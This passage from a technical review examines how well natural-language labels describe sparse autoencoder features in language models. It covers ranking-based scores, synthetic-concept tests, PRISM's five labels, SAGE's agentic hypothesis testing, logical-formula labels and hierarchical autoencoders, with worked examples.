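- On six autoencoders, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, as explainer, judge or both also left a gap on average.

The result held up less well on larger models. Dominant features scored lower in 41.7%, 50.0% and 41.7% of the autoencoders for three sizes of Qwen3, no more than expected if there were no difference. They scored lower in 75% of those for Gemma 2 9B. The main experiments used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result applies to larger ones.

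### What a wrong ranking means

A wrong ranking can come from a poor label, a weak judge or a mixed feature. Suppose a feature responds only to days of the week and is labeled "days of the week". In one question, the high sequence mentions Tuesday, the middle one mentions Monday, and the low one mentions no day. The judge will rank the low sequence last, but the label doesn't indicate whether Tuesday or Monday activates the feature more strongly, so the judge will get the whole order right about 50% of the time.

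Now suppose a mixed feature responds strongly to Socrates and weakly to Los Angeles. The top 20 sequences are all about Socrates, so the label is "Socrates". The judge will rank the sequence about Socrates first, but it has no reason to rank the one about Los Angeles above an unrelated one, so it will again get that order right about 50% of the time. The mixed feature with an incomplete label gets the same score as the clean feature with an accurate one.

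This also makes 50% a useful comparison, as well as the 16.7% expected from guessing. Scores of 62% and 64% suggest that the labels usually help the judge tell active text from inactive text and contain some information about strength. A score of 62% doesn't mean that 62% of features stand for one concept.

Zhang and Wang accept much of this. They write that such scores don't measure how many concepts a feature represents, since a label can list several. This is one reason they limit labels to 15 words. The limit makes it harder for a label to list triggers, but it also penalizes correct labels for mixed features, such as "Socrates or Los Angeles". They call dominant features "systematically less interpretable", which gets the direction right but makes the 2.3-point difference sound bigger than it is.

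### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can count mixed features directly when they create the data, because they know which concepts are present in each example. Zhang and Wang did this in three ways.

The first experiment checked whether the ranking test is sensitive to how strongly text activates a feature. For each of 80 synthetic features, it compared a correct label with one that reversed which text activates the feature strongly and which moderately. Both labels imply the same yes-or-no answers about whether a text activates the feature. Ranking scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, guessing strengths on a scale did so for 67, and tests in the style of detection and fuzzing did so for at most 22. This shows that ranking uses information that the usual scores ignore, but not that it can recognize a mixed feature.

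The second check used 105 autoencoders trained on synthetic activations built from 128 known concepts. For each feature, it measured how much more closely the activations tracked the best-matching concept than the second-best. This difference was significantly smaller for dominant features in 71 of the 105 autoencoders (68%). The result agrees with the one on real models and doesn't depend on a language model as judge.

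The third check asked whether a feature is active only when one particular concept is present, on 210 synthetic autoencoders that included those 105. Suppose that a concept is present in a share *p* of all examples and in a share *r* of the examples on which the feature is active. The containment score is

(*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The measure is 1 for a feature that is active only when the concept is present, even if the feature is often inactive when the concept is present, and averages 0 for a feature unrelated to the concept. At each dictionary size from 128 to 1,024 units, dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11.

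The average scores were low in both groups, which is more striking than the difference between them. If a concept occurs in 20% of examples, a score of 0.1 means that only 28% of the examples that activate the feature contain the concept. By this measure, the average feature in both groups was far from representing a single concept. The scores may be low partly because the measure counts every positive activation, however weak.

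Zhang and Wang also compared each feature with combinations of concepts. The dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with their best single concept, 0.14 with an "and" combination, and 0.62 with an "or" combination. For the other features, the figures were 0.27, 0.07 and 0.36. On average, "or" combinations therefore matched the features in both groups better than single concepts or "and" combinations did. This is the most direct evidence in these studies of separate, possibly unrelated triggers, but it comes from synthetic data.

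None of the checks on autoencoders trained with known concepts included writing natural-language labels for the features and scoring those labels. The checks therefore can't show how often a mixed feature's label passes a cut-off, which is the most important part of the formula.

Other studies with known concepts have the same gap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) identified the units with the highest average activation for each of several concepts and measured how much these sets overlapped. Autoencoder features overlapped less than the base model's neurons, and an autoencoder with 65,000 units had less overlap than one with 16,000. Some overlap remained, but a feature shared between concepts may be broad instead of mixed. For example, a food feature would respond to both fruit and bread.

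Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use images in which people have marked the concepts. They match features to those concepts, then change one attribute of an image and check whether the matched features respond as expected. A larger dictionary could make the responses worse, whereas in the language model study larger dictionaries had less overlap between concepts. The two measures differ, since an oversized dictionary can have little overlap between concepts and still split one concept among many features.

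### One concept spread over several features

Besides the pair for "the" and "whose", Zhang and Wang give another example of feature sharding, where one effect is spread over features that are active in different contexts. In a small Pythia model, one feature is active on "they" and another on "he" and "she", and their writing directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76.

Sharding seems to be less common than a simple count suggests. Among pairs of features with similar writing directions, 21.5% were active at mostly separate positions, compared with 80% of matched pairs with dissimilar directions. Two features chosen at random are rarely active together, so separation alone is weak evidence of sharding. GPT-5.6 Sol then read contexts from the separated pairs without knowing which pairs had similar directions. It consistently identified two subclasses of a shared category in 15.8% of the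 similar pairs and 3.3% of the others. In about half of the pairs, it had too little evidence to judge.

Sharding doesn't make a feature mixed, since "they" would be an accurate label, but it can change the hidden-mixture rate. If 10 of 100 features with passing labels are mixed, the rate is 10%. If a larger autoencoder splits each of the 90 clean features into two that also pass, the rate falls to 10/190, or about 5%, although the same 10 mixed features remain.

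### Why training can favor mixed features

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, attribute mixing to which concepts occur together in the data. They call the average number of active units the rate, and the average squared reconstruction error the distortion. In their simplified model, each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The directions are at right angles to each other, and units are either on or off.

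Take three concepts, salt, pepper and rain, and an autoencoder with only two units. The best it can do with one concept per unit is to represent pepper and rain and leave out salt, the rarest concept. It could instead use one unit for salt and pepper together and one for rain. Here are the errors, with invented frequencies:

| Concepts present | Share of passages | Error with units for pepper and rain | Error with units for salt-and-pepper and rain |
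|---|---|---|---|
| salt and pepper | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| salt only | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| pepper only | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| rain only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| none | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The combined unit halves the error, and the autoencoder also uses fewer active units on average (0.30 instead of 0.34). In general, if *i* is the omitted concept and *j* the one that it would join, the combined unit wins when

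*p*(*i* and *j*) + *p*(all three) > *p*(*j* only) + *p*(*j* and *k*)

where each term is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. What matters is how often the concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. Two independent concepts could also be worth combining if both are common enough.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring less mixing can never improve the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion at a given rate. They conclude that mixing is partly a property of the data and that better training methods alone can't remove it without worsening the rate or distortion.

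The combined unit in this example is active only when salt and pepper are both present. It is therefore a compositional feature, and "salt and pepper" would be an accurate label. Mencattini and colleagues still count it as polysemantic because their definition depends on the unit's direction. They score a unit's polysemanticity as 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and that of the closest concept. A direction halfway between two concepts at right angles scores 0.5, whatever text activates the unit.

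A unit that can be partly active would probably become a feature with separate triggers. On a passage that mentions only pepper, the error is 1 if the combined salt-and-pepper unit is off. At half strength, the unit writes half of pepper and half of salt, and the error falls to (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. Unless the sparsity penalty is high, training should favor a unit that is active at half strength on either ingredient alone. The top-activating examples would then all mention both ingredients, and an explainer given only those would miss the weaker triggers.

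This mechanism explains features that mix concepts often found together better than it explains features that mix concepts like Socrates and Los Angeles. Concepts often found together tend to be related, so an umbrella label for them may be reasonable. The calculation also assumes an autoencoder with fewer units than concepts. In larger autoencoders, the sparsity penalty can still favor combinations, as with the blue square.

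### Testing the measures of mixing

Mencattini and colleagues derive a condition that any valid measure of mixing should meet. If two autoencoders are each the best of their kind, and one has fewer active units and a smaller error, that one has less room to keep concepts separate and should be at least as mixed as the other. They tested measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on autoencoders trained on Gemma activations. For every pair in which one autoencoder was at least as good on both active units and error, and better on one, they checked whether a measure wrongly rated that autoencoder as less mixed. A perfect measure would be wrong on 0% of pairs, and a random one on 50%.

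| Measure | What it tests | Wrong on TopK autoencoders | Wrong on ReLU autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | whether a language model can use the labels to predict activations | 89% | 99% |
| Sparse probing | whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept | 35% | 71% |
| Splitting | whether a concept is divided among several features | 44% | 41% |

On the TopK autoencoders, the label-based score did worst of the nine measures, behind much simpler ones. No measure did well, and on the ReLU autoencoders only splitting beat a random measure.

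The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. A formula that adds the number of active units to the error and negates the sum would always satisfy it, even though the formula measures nothing about concepts.

The test may also be unfair to label scores. The proof applies to the best possible autoencoders of one class, while the test compares autoencoders that researchers actually trained. A larger or better-trained autoencoder can have fewer active units, a smaller error and less mixing at the same time. SAEBench includes dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 units, so if the comparison pooled these sizes, some of the "wrong" answers from the label-based score may be right. Mencattini and colleagues present the results as evidence of misalignment, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

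Their test also compares whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether a high score for one feature is misleading. The table lists the main figures that bear on the hidden-mixture rate:

| Figure | Sample | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the activating text falls outside the label (Huang and colleagues) | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8 | whether that text is unrelated to the label, or how autoencoder units compare |
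| 6% of features are inactive on at least half of the lookalike text (Tian and colleagues) | 1,347 autoencoder features that scored at least 0.9 | whether the features have additional triggers |
| 19 of 50 labels fail an audit (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | 50 Gemma 2 features | how many of the failures come from mixing |
| About 10% of features are not interpretable (*Llama Scope*) | 768 features rated by GPT-4o, with a subset checked by hand | mixing among the other 90%, or in weak activations |
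| 25% of features are relevant to sentiment (Enkhbayar) | the 512 most active features in one layer | whether any feature is mixed |
| 61.8% against 64.1% correct rankings (Zhang and Wang) | over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders | whether the label, the judge or the feature caused an error |
| Containment of 0.08 to 0.09 against 0.10 to 0.11 (Zhang and Wang) | 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data | label scores, or results on real text |
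| 89% against 35% wrong comparisons (Mencattini and colleagues) | TopK autoencoders on Gemma | whether the label of any one feature is accurate |

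## Giving a feature several labels, a structured label or a revised one

One short phrase rarely describes a mixed feature well, so some researchers give a feature several labels, a label built from "and", "or" and "not", or a label that an agent tests and revises. Others would keep the short label and train the autoencoder differently, so that its features are easier to describe.

### Five labels for every feature

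Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give every feature five labels. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Run the model on web text in passages of 512 tokens, and average the feature's activation over each passage.
2. Take 1,000 passages at evenly spaced points within the top 1% of these averages, instead of the 1,000 strongest.
3. Use a small model to turn each passage into a vector, so that similar passages lie close together, and divide the vectors into five groups by distance.
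4. Show the explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 most strongly activating passages from each group, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
5. Turn the five labels into vectors and average the similarity of all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the feature is mixed.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose that two labels on the same subject have a similarity of 0.9 and two on different subjects 0.3. Five labels about time then have an average pairwise similarity of 0.9. Three labels about time and two about food form four pairs on the same subject and six on different subjects, so their average is (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.54.

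In one of the paper's examples, PRISM labels feature 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, a neuron that OpenAI's researchers had tagged as possibly monosemantic. The labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron responds to a very diverse set of concepts.

The neuron in this example may have only one trigger. Numbers and indefinite articles both come before nouns and indicate how many, and people use both when they write about their experiences. A neuron that responded to these words could therefore produce all three labels. PRISM groups whole passages, so it partly sorts them by subject, but a neuron may respond to particular tokens whatever the subject. Testing the neuron on personal stories without articles or numbers, and on impersonal text full of them, would help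 show whether it has one trigger or several.

### The advantage of picking the best label

To score a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The researchers compare the feature's average activation on those texts with its average activation on 1,000 random ones, a procedure they adapted from *CoSy* (2024), an earlier method for evaluating labels. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested about 60 features in each of four settings:

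| Features | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | One label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The single labels for GPT-2 XL came from OpenAI. The rest came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues and are also based on each feature's effect on the output.

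The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is much higher than 0.64, but it is the best of five attempts, while the 0.64 comes from one. Kopf and colleagues measured the effect of the extra attempts with two controls. In one, they formed the groups from random text with randomly placed marks, and in the other, they gave each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons.

| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
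|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from shuffled random text | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five labels written from shuffled text scored slightly higher than OpenAI's single label, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Much of that high score is due to chance. With ten texts per label, a useless label scores 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the highest of five such scores averages about 0.61. Ten texts written from the same label also tend to resemble one another, which probably makes the scores vary more. A fairer test would pick the best label using five of the texts and score it on the other five, or give the single-label method five attempts.

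The average score of the five labels is a better measure of whether they are right. If a neuron has five triggers, text about any of them should activate it, so all five labels should score well. PRISM's labels average 0.65, which is higher than the controls' score, so they contain information about the neurons. This average is about the same as the score of OpenAI's single label.

Five labels could still improve on a single label even if each is no better on its own, because together they might cover more of what the feature responds to. The scores can't show this because they measure only whether text that fits a label activates the feature. To measure coverage, researchers would have to randomly sample activating passages and count how many match at least one of the five labels.

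PRISM's labels also depend on strong activations. When Kopf and colleagues built them from the quarter of passages with the lowest average activations, the best label scored 0.69 and the average label 0.53, nearly the same scores as for labels written from shuffled text.

### Why the scores for autoencoder units are near chance

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than autoencoder units. Part of the difference may come from the method, which suits features that are often active.

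Suppose a unit is active on one passage in a thousand. The 1,000 sampled passages come evenly from the top 1%, so only about 100 of them activate the unit. The other 900 are unrelated to it but still affect how the five groups form, and some groups may contain hardly any activating text.

Averaging over 512 tokens also favors diffuse activity, so the passage with the clearest trigger can rank below one with weak activity on many tokens. A passage where the unit has an activation of 50 on a single token averages about 0.1, while one where it has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens averages about 0.2.

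Gemma's units average 0.43, which is below chance, possibly because the texts written from a label often fail to activate the unit. If none of the ten texts activates it but a share *q* of random texts does, the score is (1 − *q*)/2 when ties count as half. A *q* of 14% would give 0.43. The earlier single-label method also scored only 0.57 and 0.58 on autoencoder units, so the use of five labels is not the only cause of the low scores.

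### Measuring mixture by how the labels are worded

PRISM calculates its mixture score only by comparing a feature's labels with one another. If the explainer writes five vague labels, such as "various nouns" and "terms used in different contexts", the feature appears to represent one concept. A feature that responds to one word in five subjects appears mixed if the explainer describes the subjects instead of the word.

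Of the four sets of features, Gemma's autoencoder units had the most similar labels, so they were the least mixed by that measure, but their labels also had the lowest scores. Similar labels are weak evidence that a feature has few triggers if they don't predict its activity. For the Llama neurons, the five labels were often hardly more alike than labels drawn at random from different neurons. The neurons could be extremely mixed, or the labels could be poor, as their average score of 0.52 suggests.

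Kopf and colleagues also compared the measure with human judgment. Without seeing PRISM's labels, one co-author read the passages for six features and rated how mixed each feature was. The ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores. For one feature, the co-author wrote "time measurements" where Gemini had written "units of time" for nearly every group. But six features and one annotator are too few to validate the measure, and the co-author saw the same five groups as Gemini, so the comparison couldn't have exposed a fault in the grouping.

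Meng and colleagues instruct their filter's judge to reject features whose marked tokens have unrelated meanings or functions, even if the surrounding passages look similar. This is closer to what "mixed" means than judging a feature's description, because it examines what the feature responds to.

Another problem is that every feature gets five groups. Kopf and colleagues expect a feature with one concept to get five similar labels, and the similarity score to show this. But a reader who sees only the labels could still mistake "days in sports schedules" and "days in weather forecasts" for two triggers. The explainer may also miss a rare trigger. A trigger that accounts for 20 of the 1,000 passages will probably share a group with other text, and the explainer reads only the 20 strongest passages in each group.

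A group of passages can also remain mixed after the split. One PRISM label for GPT-2 XL reads "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances", and another includes the health benefits of avocado, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of parasites in reptiles. The prompt calls for a common pattern and has no option for reporting that there isn't one, so splitting the passages doesn't let the explainer abstain.

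### Revising a label after testing it

Two newer methods don't fix the number of labels in advance, and they test each label on the network before accepting it.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a broad description that includes every plausible cue in a neuron's top-activating passages. They split this description into single conditions and group those that mean nearly the same thing, and each group becomes a label. A model then rewrites each label over several rounds, and after each round it is shown how well the label predicts the neuron's activations.

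The method found between 4.5 and 5.5 labels per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The count depends on how many separate conditions the first description contains, and the instructions favor including too many, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Llama's neurons are twice as mixed.

Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested, with most of the gain in the first five rounds. Both versions compared had the same number of labels, but only one used rewriting, so the gain is evidence for revising labels, not for having several.

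*SAGE* lets an agent design experiments. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that most strongly activate an autoencoder feature and writes several hypotheses, at least one about text that should not activate it. It writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the software measures the feature's activation on that sentence. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tests it again with a different sentence. At the end, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label. A feature with two triggers should end up with two accepted hypotheses.

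The researchers compared SAGE with labels that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt from the same passages, using Neuronpedia's method. They took ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences written from the label that reach at least half of the feature's highest activation in the ten passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on other passages. The table averages the four layers:

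| Model | Generative accuracy, one attempt | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one attempt | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's biggest gains are on generative accuracy, the measure closest to its own procedure of writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. Its gains on predictive accuracy are smaller, and almost zero for Qwen3. This may help explain why Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent only matched Delphi, since they scored it on detection and similar measures.

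Experiments can correct a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia described one Qwen3 feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't". The top-activating passages probably all contained "can't", which fits both descriptions, so only a test on other contractions could distinguish between them.

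Another Qwen3 feature has two accepted hypotheses. One is the ordinary noun "amnesty", but not the name Amnesty International. The other is a set of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words have no meaning in common. They all contain an *m* followed by an *st*, but that pattern alone doesn't explain the feature, because according to SAGE's label it is inactive on "Amsterdam" and "hamster". A two-part label is therefore better than one about spelling until somebody finds a rule that covers every case.

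SAGE can score as well on both measures without finding the second part. If the label named only "amnesty", sentences written from it would still activate the feature, so generative accuracy would be just as high. Predictive accuracy could fall, but only if the test passages included the other words.

### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Researchers studied labels with several parts before language models wrote such labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described neurons in an image classifier with logical formulas. Mu and Andreas used a set of images in which people had marked the regions that show water, grass, blue and about 1,100 other concepts. A search started with single concepts and joined them with "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

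The search compares the area where the neuron is strongly active with the area that fits the formula. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose that a neuron is active on eight image regions, to use invented counts for one of the paper's formulas:

| Formula | Regions that fit | Active regions that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 10 | 5 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
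| water or river | 14 | 8 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 9 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

The "or" raises coverage from 5/8 to 1, and the "and not" raises precision from 8/14 to 8/9. IoU is high only when coverage and precision are both high, because 1/IoU = 1/coverage + 1/precision − 1. A formula can describe a feature with two triggers, a conjunction or an exception, which are hard to express in a single noun phrase.

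In the real network, the best single-concept label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields reached 0.17. A good summary of it would be "sports fields except football fields". Averaged over all 512 neurons in the layer, IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, so most of the mismatch between concept and neuron remained even with the best formulas.

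Mu and Andreas also inspected the formulas of 128 random neurons. They judged that 88 of the neurons (69%) had a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. In 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection even though the images did. For example, the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" matches a neuron for vertical rails, a concept that nobody had marked in the images. A list joined by "or" can therefore look like a mixture just because the vocabulary has no word for what its members share.

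They also applied the method to a small network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts were words and parts of speech. One neuron tended to be active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. For images, scores improved little once formulas had more than ten concepts, but for text they were still rising at 30. This may mean that the text neurons had complicated triggers, or that single words and parts of speech are poor building blocks for describing them.

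The usual search can miss the best formula because it doesn't try every combination, which would take about 280 trillion operations. A later paper, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, introduces an algorithm that finds the best formula in about the same time. When concepts overlap, as "water" and "blue" do, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the usual search are not the best available. A formula can therefore partly reflect the search procedure instead of the neuron.

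The method also needs data in which people have marked every concept. *CoSy* notes that this mostly limits it to a particular kind of image network. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses other models instead of people to mark the concepts, and lets the user add or remove concepts after seeing the results. This makes the vocabulary much easier to extend, but the marking model's mistakes can end up in the formula.

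For language model features, a language model could do the marking, and the component-based labels of Ma and colleagues are already a step towards this. Formulas have an advantage over prose because they distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", while a prose label such as "love and coffee" could mean either.

### What longer labels cost

The most obvious drawback is the compute required. PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on a high-end graphics processor to produce the five labels, and three more to write the test sentences. At nine minutes each, labeling a million features would take one processor 17 years, whereas ordinary labels for them would cost about $200. Kopf and colleagues also found that smaller explainer models wrote generic labels, so PRISM needed a strong commercial model.

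SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per round of testing when it starts with ten hypotheses, so a single round for each of 16,000 features would take more than 400 million tokens. Predictive accuracy improves only slightly with more hypotheses, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Using this many tokens per feature is easier to justify for the few features that matter most to an analysis, such as those that Zhang and Wang found account for a large share of all activation.

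Five labels also take longer to read than one, and the reader has to decide whether they describe different things. Experiments can produce more detail than is useful. One SAGE label for a Gemma feature describes an "m-final subword detector" with a "vowel+m hierarchy (UM ≥ OM > um > AM/IM)". This may be accurate, but most people would need to read it several times before they could use it to predict where the feature is active.

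Scores may not penalize a label for adding loosely related phrases, and some reward it. Suppose a label matches 80% of a feature's activating passages and 1% of other text, so that its detection score is (0.80 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.895. Adding four loosely related phrases raises these figures to 95% and 5%, and the score rises to 0.95. But if the feature is active on one passage in a thousand, precision, the share of matching passages that activate the feature, falls from about 7% to 2%.

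Logical formulas have a similar problem. Raising the maximum length can't lower the best possible IoU on the data used for the search, since all the shorter formulas are still available. Some of the improvement from 0.059 to 0.099 could therefore come from fitting chance patterns in that data. Testing the formulas on new images would show how much.

### Changing the feature instead of the label

A more ambitious approach is to train an autoencoder whose features are easier to describe. Many of the hard cases arise when a specific feature activates in place of a general one, as with the S-words feature that is inactive on "short". Hierarchical autoencoders are designed to prevent this by representing both concepts, with the general one as the parent of the specific one.

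Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four autoencoders together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 units. Most units at one level have a parent at the level above. For each parent with children, the training loss includes the term

‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

which pushes the children to add up to the parent. During training, the method also replaces 5% of the units at random with the sum of their children. In one of the resulting trees, a unit for time has children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily unit has children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for parts of the day.

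A tree like this is similar to a structured label. A reader could label the parent "time" and look at the children to see what it includes. But Luo and colleagues warn that their labels oversimplify what the units respond to, and that a parent isn't always active when its child is.

They compared each level with a standard autoencoder of the same size, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The absorption score is higher when fewer general units have gaps:

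| Units | Absorption score, standard | Absorption score, hierarchical | Label score, standard | Label score, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| 4,096 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| 8,192 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| 16,384 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.861 | 0.869 |

The larger hierarchical autoencoders have clearly less absorption than the standard ones, so their labels should need fewer exceptions. But the label scores are almost the same, and the standard autoencoder scores higher at the two smaller sizes. This isn't strong evidence against the hierarchy, because a score of this kind can barely detect an exception or a second trigger that an umbrella term covers.

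*Tree SAE* (2026) enforces the hierarchy more strictly by setting a child's activation to zero wherever its parent is inactive. If a "short" unit is a child of the S-words unit, it can be active only where the S-words unit is also active, which removes the incentive for the gap. On GPT-2 Small, this design did much better than a standard one on absorption and had a much lower rate of feature composition, the kind of merging that produces a "blue square" unit. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did about as well on both. Automated label scores were again similar for all three.

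Labels need fewer conjunctions when there is less composition, and fewer exceptions when there is less absorption. These results don't show that fewer units respond to unrelated things, and some of the paper's examples suggest that such units remain. One parent unit in a Tree SAE responds mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but is also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A standard method for finding parents and children counts the unit for party names as its child because the parent is active whenever the child is. Another parent unit is active on about 20% of tokens and has no interpretable meaning.

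The strict rule could create weak activations like these. If training assigns a unit for party names to a parent about time, that unit can activate only where the parent is active, so the loss falls if the parent is slightly active on party names. *Tree SAE* also reassigns inactive children to parents based partly on how much error the parents leave, not on meaning. It is unknown whether this happens often, but it would make a parent that responds to one concept respond to several.

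Tree SAEs also have more units that never activate than other designs do, because a child under an inactive parent can't learn. And training a new autoencoder doesn't help anyone who needs to understand a neuron, or a feature from an existing collection that other work already uses.

We can't expect training to remove every mixed feature, because using one unit for two concepts can be more efficient when they often occur together. The features that remain mixed would need labels that can join concepts with "or".
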